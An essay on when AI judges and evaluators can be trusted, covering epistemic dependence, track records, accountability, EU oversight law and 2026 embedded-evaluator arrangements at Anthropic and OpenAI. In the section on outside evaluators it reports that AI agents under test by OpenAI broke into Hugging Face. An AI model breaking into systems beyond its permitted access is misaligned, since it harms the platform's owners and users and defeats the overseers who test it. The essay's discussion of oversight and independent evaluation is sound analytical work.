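Patients can't check most medical advice themselves, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that they can still have good reason to believe it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so even they had to take much of their own result on trust. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that such beliefs depend on the experts' character, because experts have to be competent, honest, careful and aware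 of the limits of what they know.

A developer can measure an AI judge's competence and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Questions about honesty and care apply mainly to the people who built the judge and reported its results.

Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree. The table applies them to a doctor and an AI judge who disagree about the ibuprofen answer.

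| Evidence | Doctor | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Can answer objections | Can answer objections, but may defend a wrong verdict just as fluently |
| Agreement of other experts | A second opinion | Other models' verdicts, which often contain the same errors |
| Credentials | A licence and specialist exams | Benchmark results |
| Interests and biases | Payments from drug companies, for example | Its developer's interests, and a preference for related models |
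| Track record | Patients' outcomes, which few patients can look up | Past verdicts, if somebody has compared them with outcomes |

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence for deciding which experts to trust. Few people can check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. He also warns that agreement among experts adds little if the others merely repeat the first one's opinion.

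Using this evidence doesn't require a special human sense of who deserves trust, and people's unaided sense is poor. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 papers in which people tried to tell lies from truths, mostly without special aids. People were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The crowdworkers who overlooked errors in assertive answers had a similar weakness, and laypeople were barely better than GPT-5-mini at detecting deception by an AI. These results give little support to the claim that people are generally better than automated evaluators at judging trustworthiness.

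### How long a track record has to be

People already depend on machines whose workings they don't understand. Suitably equipped airliners land automatically in fog too thick for pilots to see the runway. Regulators allow this because manufacturers have shown that the equipment very rarely fails.

The length of record required depends on how rare the failures must be. If a judge makes dangerous errors at a rate p, the probability that n verdicts contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

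p ≈ 3/n

so 300 verdicts without a dangerous error show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such verdicts. Somebody also has to find out whether each verdict was right, and the cases must resemble those the judge will grade next. A pregnancy test can stay the same for years, but a developer may replace an AI judge after a few months, and the new model's record then starts almost from nothing.

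Medical laboratories show how an institution can take responsibility for a machine's results without repeating its work. American rules require most laboratories to test samples from an outside programme, typically five samples three times a year, without knowing the correct results. For most tests they must get at least 80% right, and a laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose permission to run the test. An outside organisation could check AI judges the same way, using answers whose faults specialists have already identified. Fifteen samples a year would reveal only gross failures, so an AI judge would need many more.

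### Whether people accept a machine's verdict

Min Kyung Lee (2018) asked people about decisions that either a manager or an algorithm had made. People considered the two equally fair and trustworthy at assigning tasks and scheduling shifts. For hiring and for evaluating employees' work, they considered the algorithm less fair and trusted it less, although the decisions were identical.

Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge (2019) found that people were reluctant to use medical AI even when it was as accurate as a doctor, and that they worried it would ignore what was unusual about them. The reluctance disappeared when the AI only advised a doctor who made the decision, and also when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised.

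Procedure also affects how fair a judge seems. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) had about 6,000 people rate the fairness of imaginary court proceedings. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI ones, but a hearing and understandable reasons raised the ratings of both. An AI judge that offered these could seem roughly as fair as a human judge who didn't.

These experiments measured reactions to short descriptions, mostly before chatbots were common, and people may behave differently when a real decision affects them. Tennis players, for example, now accept automated verdicts on whether a ball landed in or out. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras and software in 2025. During one match that year, staff accidentally switched off part of the system, which then missed a ball that had landed out. The organisers apologised to the player but kept the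 system. A machine's verdict on a ball's position is easier to accept than its verdict on an employee's performance, because the ball's position is a matter of fact.

People don't always insist on human judgment, but they often prefer it when the decision is personal. That preference is a reason to employ human reviewers only if they do something useful. A doctor's name can make an answer more acceptable without making it more accurate. Online participants similarly saw more empathy in answers they believed a physician had written.

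### Who answers for the verdict

The argument that AI judges can't be held accountable applies even if they are accurate and popular. If a doctor wrongly approves the ibuprofen answer, the patient's family can demand an explanation, sue, or complain to the medical board, which can revoke the doctor's license. This gives the doctor a reason to be careful before approving an answer. An AI judge can write an explanation when asked, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict, and the judge has no money or career to lose.

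Human evaluators are not always accountable, however. Accountability comes from the duties and powers attached to a role, and many human evaluators have neither. A crowdworker who approves the same answer is usually anonymous to the patient and will never hear that it harmed her. Journals often keep reviewers' names secret. Even court judges generally can't be sued over their rulings, and answer for them mainly by giving reasons that a higher court can reject.

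Whoever uses the machine can also be held responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, rejecting its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that relies on an AI evaluator could be held responsible for the evaluator's verdicts in the same way.

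The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". If neither the maker nor the user could have predicted what a machine would do, blaming either seems unfair. This argument applies to blame more than to compensation, because the law can make a company pay for harm it could not have foreseen, as it often does with defective products.

Money may not satisfy a family that wants to know why nobody thought the warning necessary. A named manager could explain why the company chose that judge, what evidence showed it was good enough, and who set the threshold for release. The manager would be accountable for the process without having read the ibuprofen answer. This supports both the layer view's claim that somebody must answer to the people harmed and the fallback view's claim that people don't have to repeat each verdict themselves.

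### When oversight exists only on paper

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. A system that grades students or ranks job applicants generally counts as high-risk, while an AI judge that only compares chatbots usually doesn't.

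These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as education and hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a bank employee sign off doesn't necessarily avoid the restriction.

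Requirements like these assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people usually can't provide the oversight the policies require. Such policies can then make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame to the person supervising it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it.

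Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human supervisor in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the supervisor absorbs the blame and protects the company or the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised both the driver and Uber's safety practices, but prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was clearly at fault, but had no control over how Uber designed the car or organised the work.

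Human reviewers may not judge independently if they see an AI judge's verdict first. A guide from the University of New Hampshire cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw a system's assessment first tended to agree with it even when it was wrong. If a developer then uses reviewers' corrections to improve the AI judge, it learns from opinions that its own verdicts have influenced. Having people grade before they see the verdict avoids this problem but takes more of their time.

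A company can test whether its oversight is real. A reviewer who approves 2,000 verdicts in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, too little time to check a medical answer. The company could also plant 60 verdicts it knows are wrong. A reviewer who approves all 60 probably catches fewer than 5% of such errors, by the 3/n rule.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

A company that designs these tests itself can make them easy to pass, so outsiders have asked to examine AI companies directly. Calls for this access grew after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a safety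 organisation that does external evaluations itself, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and office space. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. According to Anthropic, companies also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

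Evaluators can tell the public only what their agreements let them publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic made no redactions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article in the Ukrainian press, describes the October terms, which removed the veto. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of a six-week project. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

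| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of a report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Whether it considers a redaction justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
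| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses | What access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also has to approve Transluce's staff, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, including evidence that the public can't see.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what such terms mean in practice. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated right to redact covered any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in the October announcement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's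 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public, but readers can't fully check which of them was right.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers shouldn't have to depend on evaluators' judgement in this way. Cotra, who contributed to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says evaluators should publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Publishing it would also show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to choose overly friendly ones. The methods for measuring whether people could lose control of AI are still immature, so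 no evaluator has the kind of track record that Goldman recommends.

### Independence or humanity?

When the evidence is secret, readers have to consider the evaluators' interests. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its project, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is harder to call independent, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work.

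Refusing payment may not be enough to make an evaluator independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. Accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority.

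All these objections would apply equally if METR used an AI judge. An employee who grades the company's chatbot is human but not independent. METR is more independent, and it seems to automate part of its work. Cotra mentions that the Hugging Face report left out the prompts it had used. If METR ran an AI judge on every transcript from a training run and published the results, the public would probably learn more than if an employee read a few transcripts and reported privately to a manager. Most of what outside evaluation adds comes from access, expertise and freedom to publish.

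Because AI judges share errors with the models they grade, METR would still need to check some transcripts in other ways, such as having staff read them or comparing them with records of what the agents actually did.

People also contribute by talking to employees about things that appear in no transcript. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx criticised OpenAI's programme because assessors can't read the company's internal messages and only two of the assessing organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

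Even when evaluators can hold these conversations, they may not be free to report them. Apollo Research can't publish information based on what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
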